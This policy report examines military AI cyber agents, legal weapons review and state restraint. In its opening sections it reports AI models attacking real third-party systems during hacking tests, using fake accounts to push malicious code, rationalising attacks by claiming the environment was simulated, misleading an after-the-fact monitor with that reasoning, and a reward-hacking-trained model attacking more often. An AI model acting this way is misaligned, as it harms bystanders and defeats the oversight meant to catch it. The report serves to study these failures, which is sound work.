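Testers cannot yet reliably tell whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

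In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing an agent's bad behaviour just because it had said that its environment was fake. In AISI's simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from companies other than Anthropic.

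The model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a system that reviews transcripts after the fact and found that it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the attack as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the system flagged about half. A monitor should therefore assess an agent's actions separately from what the agent writes about them.

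Whether a target is real may matter less for a military agent, because its operators would tell it that the operation was real and that it was supposed to attack. Opus 4.7 is the closer comparison. It knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission because the name matched and the system was within reach. A military agent searching an adversary's network could make the same mistake about a supplier or a neighbouring business.

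The evidence that led Opus 4.7 to hold back would be less useful in such an operation. A notice forbidding access cut the model's activity by two thirds, but an enemy headquarters can display the same notice as a hospital. The makers of a weapon would have to train it to ignore such notices on legitimate targets, and it might then ignore them everywhere. This is another reason for operators to enforce a list of permitted systems outside the model wherever they can.

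Confusion about what is real could still affect military agents through their training. Anthropic suspects that training its models on many simulated tasks may have made them too quick to conclude that they are in a simulation. A military agent trained mainly on test ranges might develop the same habit. As a precaution, testers could run the same exercise with and without obvious signs that it is artificial. If the agent behaves differently, whoever approves its release should rely on the worse result.

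### What pre-release testing missed

Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 extensively before release, and outside evaluators had examined it too. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks in a preliminary evaluation. The results suggested that the model's abilities were in line with the existing trend, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. The tasks measured what the model could do, but they were not designed to test whether it would attack outsiders when it got stuck.

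Anthropic had tested for harmful behaviour and had seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. As with the 3/*n* rule, a long series of clean trials supports conclusions only about similar conditions.

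Safety tests had also given a weak warning before Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. One had practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when something legitimately blocks the way. The other had not, and its training had also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in the safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out the boundary training a mistake. A military buyer could easily make the same choice, since an agent that gives up or asks for guidance is less convenient than one that carries on.

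Rewards in training can also encourage a model to persist with a task in ways its developers did not intend. Axios reported that OpenAI found some of its models had been rewarded after using unintended methods to complete tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models did. If the makers of a weapon rewarded an agent only for reaching its target, they might teach it to disregard everything else.

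It is impossible to estimate from a few incidents with commercial models how often a military agent would fail in these ways. The agent might use a smaller model that is less able to sustain a long attack, or it might have received better training about targets. But two of Anthropic's reassurances would not apply to it. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack, but a military agent would be told to do so. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the main incidents. Those safeguards block hacking in general, so a military would have to turn them off or replace them.

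A replacement would have to let permitted attacks through, which makes prohibited ones easier to miss. When Anthropic ran one of its product filters on the transcripts, it found that the filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the attack looked like a normal exercise, which the filter was instructed to allow. A filter that permits military attacks would have the same difficulty if an agent used familiar methods on the wrong target.

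Military testers can at least recreate the conditions in which these models went wrong. Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its assigned target, the research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had cut off its own access to its target. The same will often happen in real operations, because adversaries move, repair and disconnect their machines. A test programme should therefore include many trials in which the target is missing and a similar bystander system is within reach.

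The agent also needs a working way to quit. When Anthropic reran the research model with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Once it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. The option to quit is therefore most useful if the agent knows about it from the start. Testers should also check that the quit command works, since the early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times and could not.

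## Legal review and the decision to deploy

Test results also matter to a state's lawyers. Before the armed forces adopt a new weapon, the lawyers conduct a weapons review to determine whether anyone could use it lawfully. Each time a commander wants to release the weapon, someone must decide whether that particular use would be lawful.

### Who has to review a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The requirement binds the 174 states that have joined the protocol, which do not include the United States. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons*, the duty begins while a state is still studying the weapon. No rule specifically bans cyber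 capabilities, so reviewers apply the general law of war.

Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 extends a narrower duty to all states, which must ensure that the cyber means of warfare they acquire or use comply with the law of war. The manual, written by a group of legal experts, is an influential but non-binding account of how international law applies to cyber operations.

Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, in their chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, point out that the law does not define "weapon", so each state decides which software to review. Some scholars argue that malicious code is only a method of warfare, because it gives instructions and the target machine does the damage. A state outside the protocol that took this view would have no legal duty to review the code. Classification also matters for neutral countries, because a 1907 convention forbids moving munitions across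 neutral territory but lets communications pass. If a worm counts as a weapon, reviewers may have to ask whether it will cross neutral networks, a question nobody could answer for a worm with an unpredictable path.

Britain and Australia say their reviews cover cyber capabilities, and the United States says it reviews cyber capabilities that are weapons. Nayak and colleagues write that no state party to the protocol has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Some may have reviewed one in secret.

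### What the reviewer needs

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. When they review a rifle, they can assume that soldiers will choose lawful targets. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this assumption fails when software makes some of the choices. Reviewers then have to establish whether the software can follow the rules on attacks, as well as whether a person could use it lawfully.

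The developers need to tell the reviewer how the weapon enters and spreads, what triggers its payload, which decisions it makes alone and how a person can override them. The testers need to report how predictable its effects are, including harm that is unintended but foreseeable. Tattersall and Copeland put more weight on these effects than on the code, which may be too long or too complex for anyone to read in full. Tattersall and Copeland expect the state to restrict or prohibit the weapon if the reviewer cannot analyse how it will be used.

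States also choose how much of the weapon to review. Some might examine only the parts that select and attack a target, which would leave out the parts that spread the weapon. Others might follow the aviation and car industries and examine any part whose failure could cause serious harm. Only the broader review would have caught the fault in the Morris worm, which did its damage by copying itself.

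Tattersall and Copeland expect states to turn legal standards into numbers that testers can measure, such as 98% or 99% certainty that an object is a military objective. The law sets no such percentage; the standard is what would be reasonable in the circumstances. A commander who is 98% certain about one target may well be acting reasonably. But software that attacks 1,000 machines at that level of certainty will hit about 20 wrong ones, so the reviewer also needs to know how many attacks the weapon might make.

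### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, and they may not use weapons that cannot be aimed or whose effects cannot be limited. If a worm enters computers through a flaw in an operating system that soldiers and civilians both use, Tattersall and Copeland would have the reviewer ask whether it can distinguish military computers from civilian ones before it runs its payload. A worm with a reliable target check might pass even though it enters civilian machines, but a worm like NotPetya, which had no such check, would fail.

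Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An agent that floods an enemy computer system with traffic might also disable civilian systems on the same network. In 2021 Tattersall and Copeland wrote that no algorithm could judge proportionality as people do. AI models have improved greatly since then, but planners do not have to rely on a model's judgement. They can confine the weapon to closed military systems, where it can do little harm to civilians.

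The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to keep civilian harm low. If planners can find out that an air-defence network shares a link with a civilian airport, they have to look for a feasible method of attack that spares the airport.

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, Margulies (2020) proposes four groups of precautions for autonomous software: mapping the adversary's network beforehand, monitoring the software with a second system, helping to repair unintended damage, and regularly reviewing how the software performs in use. The mapping would often require spying, which Margulies considers a duty where it is feasible. Offering a repair might mean admitting to the attack, so states that value deniability will resist it.

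The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has suggested technical precautions. Malware could run only when it precisely matches the target system, operate only within a given range of network addresses, or have an off switch that works after a set time or on command. Programmers have built similar limits into malicious software for decades, so a state would find it hard to argue that these precautions were not feasible. The reviewer should still ask how often each precaution fails, not just whether the weapon has it.

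### Whether disabling a computer is an attack

Distinction and proportionality mainly govern "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual applies this term to cyber operations that are likely to injure people or damage objects. The manual's experts disagreed about whether loss of function without physical damage is enough. Most thought it was if restoring the function required replacing physical parts. Some would also have counted cases that required reinstalling the operating system.

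The ICRC defines an attack more broadly, to include any operation designed to disable a computer or network. States also disagree. France includes operations that stop a system from providing its service, even temporarily, if the adversary has to act to restore it, while Israel requires expected physical damage.

Under the narrower definitions of an attack, the mass disabling of Viasat's modems in 2022 might not have been one, because a factory reset could restore them, but under the ICRC's view it was. The case for a narrow definition is that armies have long jammed radio signals and caused other temporary disruption without anyone calling it an attack. But a narrow definition could let a state deliberately shut down a civilian payment system as long as the hardware survived. Hospitals have separate legal protection. Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations,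 but that duty is much vaguer than the rules on attacks.

The dispute also affects which software gets reviewed, since many states define a weapon by the damage it causes. A cautious state could avoid the problem by reviewing any software able to disable a service that civilians need.

### Approving the weapon and authorising its use

A weapons review is not permission to attack. Lawyers examine a particular attack separately, in what Tattersall and Copeland call an operational legal review.

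| | Weapons review | Authorisation of one use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this weapon be lawful in its expected use? | Is it lawful to release it against this target now? |
| Timing | During development and before adoption | Before each release |
| Main evidence | Design, test results and failure rates | Current intelligence about the target and who depends on it |
| Possible results | Approve, restrict or reject | Release, tighten the limits or refuse |

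Suppose reviewers approve a weapon for use on isolated military networks. A commander who wants to use it on a server that also carries a health ministry's mail cannot rely on that approval, however well the weapon did in tests. Reviewers must state the restrictions clearly enough for the commander to notice the conflict.

Because developers build many cyber weapons for a single operation, the same lawyers may review a weapon and decide on its deployment within days. They should still keep the two decisions separate, because the facts behind each can change independently. For example, the target server might carry only military mail when the lawyers approve the weapon, then start carrying the health ministry's mail the following week.

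People may be unable to reconsider the target just before an autonomous weapon attacks, so the authorisation should set the scope, the expiry date, the maximum number of machines and the actions the software may not take.

### Software that changes after approval

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and a substantial change can make an existing weapon new. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, writes that one of the most pressing questions for reviewers is how to recognise a new capability. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, draw on reviews of evolving cyber weapons for guidance on when an AI tool that learns needs to be reviewed again.

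Tattersall and Copeland hold that a weapon needs another review after any change that is more than minimal. They suggest that it might not count as new if its makers update only the method of entry and it still has the same effect on the same network. If the makers change its means of spread, its payload or its intended target, it needs further review. This standard gives too little weight to the method of entry. A new method might crash bystander systems on the way to the target even if the effect there stays the same, so the updated weapon should at least go back to the testers.

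Tattersall and Copeland leave open whether a change in the code or a change in the results should trigger the review. Software that learns may alter itself constantly, so a review of every change in how it works might never end. But if reviewers wait for the results to change, they may first learn of a problem when the weapon attacks a civilian system.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate the original legal opinion, and a central legal office has to review the weapon again. The article warns that this office cannot keep up with the pace at which soldiers now modify weapons. Self-modifying software makes this harder because no soldier decides to change the weapon, so nobody knows to ask for a review. If an agent retrained every week and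 a review took four weeks, each legal opinion would describe a version four updates old.

Reviewers could approve fixed boundaries instead of a single version. Suppose an agent's harness permits only reversible actions on listed networks, and nothing the model learns can alter the harness. The model could then improve its methods within those boundaries without a new review. A new review would be necessary if anyone changed the boundaries, or if the agent behaved differently in use than in testing. Tattersall and Copeland suggest similar tools, including locked settings and automatic notices when the software changes.

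The state's reviewers should decide whether a change to the weapon requires another review, using new evidence from the testers. A commander who needs the weapon urgently has a reason to call any change minor. Automatic notices of changes require contact with the weapon. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, which would adapt itself to each device and seldom report back, might change without reviewers knowing. Before release, reviewers would therefore need evidence that every version would keep the same limits.

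### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision, as annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for turning it on and off.

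Autonomous cyber weapons need such rules too, but the directive does not cover them. The Australian Army Research Centre's 2024 paper notes that US policy expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, and that states in general have no specific public policies on autonomous cyber capabilities. The original drafters' reasons for leaving cyber out do not imply that cyber weapons need fewer limits. Liivoja and Väljataga explain that the drafters were short of time and did not want to complicate an already difficult subject.

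The exclusion does not exempt these weapons from the law of war or from the legal review that the United States says it gives to cyber weapons. But while the exclusion remains in force, the directive does not require an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE to have a clear procedure for turning it off. The Army could still write that requirement into the contract.

### When a commander is responsible

Prosecutors could directly charge a commander who intended an autonomous cyber weapon to attack a civilian network in wartime, or who knew that it would. But Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander who sends adaptive software into a complex network may not have intended or known what it would do, and the International Criminal Court does not accept recklessness as a substitute for either.

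Buchan and Tsagourias turn instead to command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the commander must have had effective control over the subordinates and have known, or should have known, about the crimes. The commander must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them for investigation. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that software can count as a subordinate because, like a soldier, it acts within a system of command.

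Commanders could not escape liability by pleading technical ignorance. If a weapon mistook a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, or a security company published a report of its defects, the commander should have known of the danger. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to ensure that the weapon has been tested, has limits in time and space, and can recognise protected targets, but not to predict every action or test every line of code.

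If the weapon starts to attack civilians, the commander has to correct it or turn it off. If the commander cannot reach the weapon, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that he or she may have to warn the enemy that it is on their network. A warning could save civilians, but it would reveal the operation, so few commanders are likely to give one unless their orders already require it.

The requirement of effective control means that a commander must have a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, but a commander may not have that ability over software on a disconnected network. A commander could therefore reduce the risk of prosecution by releasing a weapon that nobody can supervise. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the duty to control a weapon continues after release, and that a reasonable commander would not send one where it is uncontrollable, unpredictable or untested. They are right to blame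 the decision to release the weapon, but courts have required effective control at the time of the crime, so a prosecution might still fail.

A court might also refuse to treat software as a subordinate, since the doctrine was developed to govern relations between people. Software has no guilty mind, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a wrongful act, such as attacking a civilian network, is enough to make the commander liable. Their argument remains untested, and they accept that a commander would not be liable for a weapon that pursued goals entirely outside its orders.

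The state's own responsibility is simpler. Nayak and colleagues explain that the actions of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state, whether a person or a machine carried them out. A victim would have to prove which state released the weapon, but not that any commander was guilty.

### Scoring human control

Nayak and colleagues try to measure whether people have "meaningful human control" over a weapon. They score it from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Stuxnet scores 0.44.

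| Dimension | What a high score requires | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has studied how the weapon behaves across its expected uses | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Predict | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.138 |
| Override | An operator can abort at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.087 |
| Time | Hours pass before a visible action becomes irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
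| Audit | An outside body can review a record of every action | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The total has to reach a threshold of 0.70 × *π* + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*), where *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. If *π* is 0.85 and *R* is 15, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875, about twice Stuxnet's score.

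Nayak and colleagues say that the weights are illustrative and that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. Their main finding, that none of the 11 documented operations reaches the threshold, depends little on the choice of weights. When they varied the weight on Override from 0.15 to 0.45, the threshold stayed between 0.86 and 0.89, and the highest of the 11 scored 0.66.

Adding the scores together is a more serious problem, because a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a weapon with perfect scores except for 0.60 on Override. Its total of 0.88 passes, although under the formula's assumptions an acceptable weapon scores about 0.93 on Override. A lower *π* makes the problem worse. When *π* is 0.5, the threshold is only 0.63, so a weapon that nobody can stop would pass with a total of 0.70 if its other scores were perfect.

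They therefore also require officials to check each dimension separately. But a weapon that meets the minimum on every dimension always reaches the threshold, so the total adds nothing to this check.

The formula also fits the law poorly. For a wholly civilian target, the threshold is 0.98, which a very well-controlled weapon could reach. But the rule of distinction forbids attacking such a target, no matter how well the weapon is controlled. Nayak and colleagues warn, though, that passing does not certify legal compliance.

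Some of the scores are doubtful too. A weapon with no way to abort should get 0 on Override, but Nayak and colleagues give NotPetya 0.29 even though they state that it had no built-in abort. Langner found that Stuxnet's operators could not call it off either, and a 0 on Override would lower Stuxnet's total to about 0.35. Nayak and colleagues also assign low scores where public reports lack information. They say this works against their finding that no operation passes, but low scores make that finding more likely.

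The list also includes operations that people ran, although the paper's definition excludes them. One is the attack on Viasat's modems, which scores 0.24. Volt Typhoon, which has the highest score, may be another.

Nayak and colleagues had three copies of an AI model score the same cases independently to check whether others would give similar scores. The copies agreed closely and scored every documented operation lower than the researchers had. Their agreement suggests that the scoring instructions are clear, but copies of one model may make the same errors. The copies also scored a hypothetical defensive system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 needed to pass. The researchers had scored it at 0.91, so the paper has no reliable example of a weapon that passes.

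The five dimensions are more useful when assessed separately, with a minimum score for each. A weapon bound for a disconnected network would usually score 0 on Override. The official approving its release would then have to justify using a weapon that nobody could stop, and could not offset the 0 with good scores on other dimensions.

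## Whether states will adopt limits and can show that they keep them

A government that refuses to release a weapon nobody can stop gives up the operation it would have used the weapon for, and its rivals may release such weapons anyway. States therefore have to decide which limits to keep whatever their rivals do, and which to keep only if they can see that their rivals keep them too.

### Why a state might limit its own weapons

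A badly limited weapon can hurt the state that made it. In *Offensive cyber operations*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Skingsley (2023) notes that attackers can weaken their own defences by spreading malware, opening back doors or keeping software flaws secret. A retired senior British official told Skingsley that the risk of "fratricide" is also growing as more states operate in cyberspace. Close allies can reduce this risk by sharing plans, but they don't always want to reveal where they are operating.

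Carelessness can also start a conflict that nobody wanted, because spies and saboteurs enter networks by similar methods and a victim may mistake clumsy spying for an attack. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* lists inadvertent nuclear escalation from autonomous operations as an unlikely but serious risk. However, a Cato Institute analysis of cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 found that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". Those operations came before AI agents, though, and victims may respond differently to software that causes damage its operators never chose.

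Limits on spread also protect the weapon, because every extra infection gives researchers another chance to capture a copy. Skingsley cites the argument that destructive code becomes useless once deployed because defenders adapt to it. The law of war and the duty to review weapons are further reasons for restraint.

These motives protect the attacker better than bystanders. Suppose removing a cap on copies creates a 2% chance of an escape that does $10 billion of damage, and 5% of the damage would fall on the attacker and its allies. The expected damage is $200 million, but the attacker's share is only $10 million. A government that counted only that share would remove the cap for any military gain worth more than $10 million. Legal penalties and the threat of retaliation can make it take the other $190 million into account.

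### Why it might not

Limits require time and money, and some of them make a weapon easier to detect or trace. Governments also want to use AI quickly. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US pledged to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, even Bearman (2026), who wants strict safeguards on American operations, expects that adversaries "will not wait" to turn AI into a cyber weapon.

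Fear of rivals is a stronger reason to reject some limits than others. A state benefits from a target check that keeps its weapon out of its own hospitals, even if no rival uses one. Requiring human approval is harder for a state to do alone, because a rival whose agents act without it may finish first, though attackers usually have more time than defenders.

### What the proposals ask for

*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed rules for automated attacks. It compares two spying campaigns. The Russian operators behind the SolarWinds compromise could have entered thousands of organisations, but they disabled almost all their back doors without using them. The Chinese operators who attacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers put back doors on any vulnerable server they could find, with passwords so easy to guess that criminals could use them too.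 A general rule against attacking through suppliers would have prohibited the Russian campaign, although it was the more careful of the two. The paper therefore recommends that states judge the methods used in an operation instead of banning broad categories of operation.

They ask states to test exploits and malware thoroughly, select targets carefully and prevent criminals from using any back door. Hackers should not go through a prohibited target to reach another one, so they could not use a medical device as a stepping stone, as Russian state hackers have done. Political leaders should authorise operations, and operators should log their actions. A worm needs clear boundaries, a way to recognise prohibited targets, and a kill switch that its operator can use at all times.

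Taken literally, the rule on kill switches would forbid another Stuxnet, because no operator can reliably stop a worm on a disconnected network. Adams and colleagues write that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". This is reasonable if "smarter" means better at checking its target, but it does not apply well to AI agents. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 identified that it had reached a real company but continued the attack.

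Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint civilian and military body, published its principles in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). As Lawfare summarises them, operations must be accountable, meaning they follow domestic and international law; precise in timing and targeting; and calibrated, meaning planners carefully assess the intended impact. The force contrasts its work with "reckless" operations such as NotPetya and the Exchange attack, according to The Record's *UK says its offensive cyber operations are ‘accountable, precise, and calibrated’*. The principles exclude a weapon like NotPetya, but none is specifically about automation. An official could call an agent precise because its target was well chosen, even if nobody knew what it would do before reaching it.

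Skingsley's seven recommendations deal mainly with who decides and what they need to know. Governments should keep authorisation at the highest levels, consult several departments and have independent overseers who understand the technology. Planners should guard against inadvertent harm and measure short-term and long-term effects. High-level approval suits a single planned operation better than an agent with an open goal. If a minister approves only the goal, the agent chooses the steps, so the minister should also approve the list of barred actions.

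*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, is written for victims as well as attackers. It draws on 34 interviews to define seven "red flags" for operations outside armed conflict, each of which should prompt a firm response from the affected state. One is loss of control, which covers self-copying malware without a reliable kill switch, AI-written code that nobody has thoroughly reviewed, and the compromise of more machines than the operators can oversee. Another is physical harm to people, whatever the operator intended, so a state could not excuse an injury by blaming its software.

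Interface also suggests that a state may be permitted to disable a rival's poorly controlled worm before it takes full effect. This might prevent an outbreak, but the state would rarely know enough about the rival's safeguards to be sure that the worm was out of control, and the rival could treat the intervention as an attack.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, written for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that approval before release is not enough for agents, because an agent that passes an assessment today may behave less safely in another environment next month. They call for continuous monitoring, logs, limits on what agents may do and ways to suspend them. They also recommend requiring political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk deployments. Many of these measures are meant for organisations that run agents on their own systems, and a military that has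 lost contact with a weapon cannot monitor or suspend it. The European Union's AI Act would not require these measures for weapons, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Bearman proposes eight guardrails for American AI operations that involve private companies. One would require stricter reporting to Congress whenever an operation exceeds its scope, with as much public disclosure as possible. The government could adjust the guardrails as techniques for controlling AI improve.

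| Proposal | Automation | Spread | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Operator can stop a worm at all times | Clear boundaries on where it can go | Thorough trials of exploits and malware |
| National Cyber Force | No specific principle | Precise targeting | Careful assessment of intended impact |
| Skingsley | High-level authorisation of all operations | Steps to reduce unintended effects | Measurement of effects over time |
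| Interface | No loss of operational control | No worm without a reliable kill switch | Thorough review of borrowed and AI-written code |
| Csernatoni and Pawlak | Limits on actions, and a way to suspend the agent | Red lines around hospitals and critical infrastructure | Monitoring that continues after approval |
| Bearman | Safeguards matched to the level of autonomy | Reports when an operation exceeds its scope | Safeguards adjusted as control techniques improve |

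All six would condemn a worm that attacks indiscriminately. They offer much less guidance on a carefully built agent that has a narrow target and no contact with its operators. None sets a maximum failure rate, so two states could both promise "thorough" testing when one means 30 trials and the other means 30,000.

### Why other states cannot easily check

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, slow to build and hard to copy. Software has none of these properties. If a state shows inspectors a worm with a strict target check, the state's programmers can remove the check the same day and store the new version on a small drive. Inspectors who watch a state delete a weapon also can't tell whether it has kept other copies.

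A full inspection would also deprive a state of much of its cyber arsenal, even if the state had kept every promise. Inspectors who can read a weapon's code can learn which flaw it exploits, and their own government can then repair the flaw or use it.

Spying makes agreement harder still. Skingsley quotes a description of cyber operations as "90 per cent espionage and 10 per cent hacking", and some cite this as the reason arms control in cyberspace is not feasible. Inspectors who found a means of access could not easily tell whether its owner meant to steal files or wipe them, and few governments would accept an agreement that exposed their spies.

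AI agents also make it harder for a state to show that it keeps its limits. The model inside an agent may also be used to write ordinary software, and the limits on a particular operation may be just a few lines of instructions and a list of permitted addresses. An inspector could examine the model without learning what its operators will tell it to do.

### Published procedures

Outsiders can more easily check how a state approves its weapons than what the weapons contain. In Britain, the defence and foreign secretaries are jointly accountable for the National Cyber Force's operations, and a parliamentary committee oversees its activities. In the United States, the defence secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations. Skingsley lists five risks that can make an operation sensitive, including actual collateral effects and a medium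 or higher estimate of them.

Such rules give legislators with access to secret information a chance to find out if a promise has been broken. They work less well for a weapon that seldom reports back, like the agents the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. If an agent shuts down a clinic and then deletes itself, the defence secretary may not know of any collateral effects to report.

Procedures can also change without rivals seeing the new text. President Obama held the authority to approve offensive cyber operations. In 2018, President Trump delegated much of that authority to the defence secretary through a memorandum that remains classified, and President Biden reportedly adjusted it in 2022. Even friendly governments can be reluctant to explain their rules. Some of the states Skingsley approached were not ready to give interviews.

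### Evidence from captured software

After an attack, investigators can sometimes check a state's conduct without its cooperation. Adams and colleagues want norms that allow this, and they note that the devices an attacker used as stepping stones are sometimes easy to identify afterward. Investigators may also be able to tell from captured code whether a worm had an expiry date, a target check or a cap on copies, as they could with Stuxnet.

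This evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose a state carries out 20 operations a year, omits a promised limit in one out of five, and loses enough code in one out of ten for investigators to tell whether the limit was there. If these chances are independent, each operation has a 2% chance of exposing a breach. The chance that at least one breach is exposed is about 33% after a year and 87% after five years. Captured code is therefore more likely to expose a habit of violations than a single violation. This fits Adams and colleagues' advice to judge a state's behaviour over time, since one misfire does not prove irresponsibility.

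Agents will probably leave less evidence than worms. If an agent's model runs on the operators' servers, investigators may find the commands it sent but not its instructions or its list of permitted systems. An agent that deletes itself may leave even less. Investigators also have to identify the attacker before they can accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

### Technical ways to protect secrets while checking

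Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist who studies arms control in cyberspace, has looked for ways for states to build trust without revealing their arsenals. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed ExTRUST, a system that would let states compare their stockpiles of secret software flaws. Each state would enter its flaws in encoded form, and a joint calculation would find those that appear in more than one stockpile without exposing the others. The states could then consider disclosing the shared flaws so that owners can repair them. They would give up relatively little, because a flaw that a rival also knows is less valuable as a weapon and more dangerous to leave unrepaired.

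ExTRUST could shrink stockpiles, but a state could leave its best flaws out of the comparison, which would also show nothing about the limits on a finished weapon. Reinhold has also proposed that states keep tamper-proof records of network traffic, so that a state wrongly accused of an attack could show that it was not involved, which might prevent a mistaken retaliation. The records would be less useful against a state that launched its weapon from machines abroad.

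A state could also prove that it had reviewed a weapon before using it. It would combine the code, the review and a long random number, run them through a calculation that is impractical to reverse, and publish only the result. If the weapon later caused an incident, the state could release the review and the random number. Anyone with a captured copy of the code could then repeat the calculation, and a matching result would show that the review existed before the attack and covered exactly that code. Until the state released the random number, investigators could not use the published result to trace a captured copy to it.

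The state would still choose which reviews to release. If it published 50 results and later released five of the reviews, nobody would learn anything about the other 45, or about weapons it never registered. An agent that rewrote itself on each machine would not match the published result.

### Promises and built-in constraints

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its subject is much broader than cyber weapons, but a promise to limit those weapons raises similar problems. One approach is to give a government more to lose by breaking its promise, for example by making the promise publicly so that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Another is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the feared conduct difficult or impossible.

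Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in promises that rely on a penalty for breaking them. The gain from breaking a promise may grow until it exceeds the penalty, and a government's intentions may change. The American approval rules illustrate the second weakness, since a rival reassured by the Obama rule in 2017 would have had to reconsider a year later. Governments are also most tempted to break a promise about autonomous weapons during a war, when damage to their reputation may seem minor.

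A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both weaknesses, but it is very hard to guarantee foreclosure of something that can be copied. Patell and Guest include escrow and automatic degradation among their more speculative mechanisms. In a cyber weapon, the closest equivalents would be a payload that needs a second key held by a neutral party, and an expiry date that the operators cannot extend. Either could restrain a weapon after release, but rivals would have to trust that the state had not built another version without the constraint. These mechanisms would therefore do more to protect bystanders from one weapon than to reassure rivals about a whole arsenal.

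### Prohibiting some weapons or setting conditions

The case for prohibition rests partly on how bad the worst failure could be. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that fully autonomous military agents create a credible path to catastrophe, and that people concerned with AI risk have paid too little attention to losing control of such agents. If one failure could be catastrophic, a condition that works 99% of the time may not be good enough. A ban can also be easier to apply after an incident, because investigators with a captured copy of the weapon can usually tell whether it replicates itself but may argue for years about whether its makers tested it enough.

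Adams and colleagues give the best reply. They think broad norms are technically ambiguous and impossible to enforce, and that adversaries have no reason to give up a powerful method unless they expect the United States to do the same. The 1972 ban on biological weapons supports both sides. States agreed to it without an inspection system, which shows that a ban does not have to wait for verification, but the Soviet Union then secretly broke it on a large scale. Dubber and Lazar themselves think these agents will inevitably be developed, and they propose defensive AI and non-digital backups as well as political measures.

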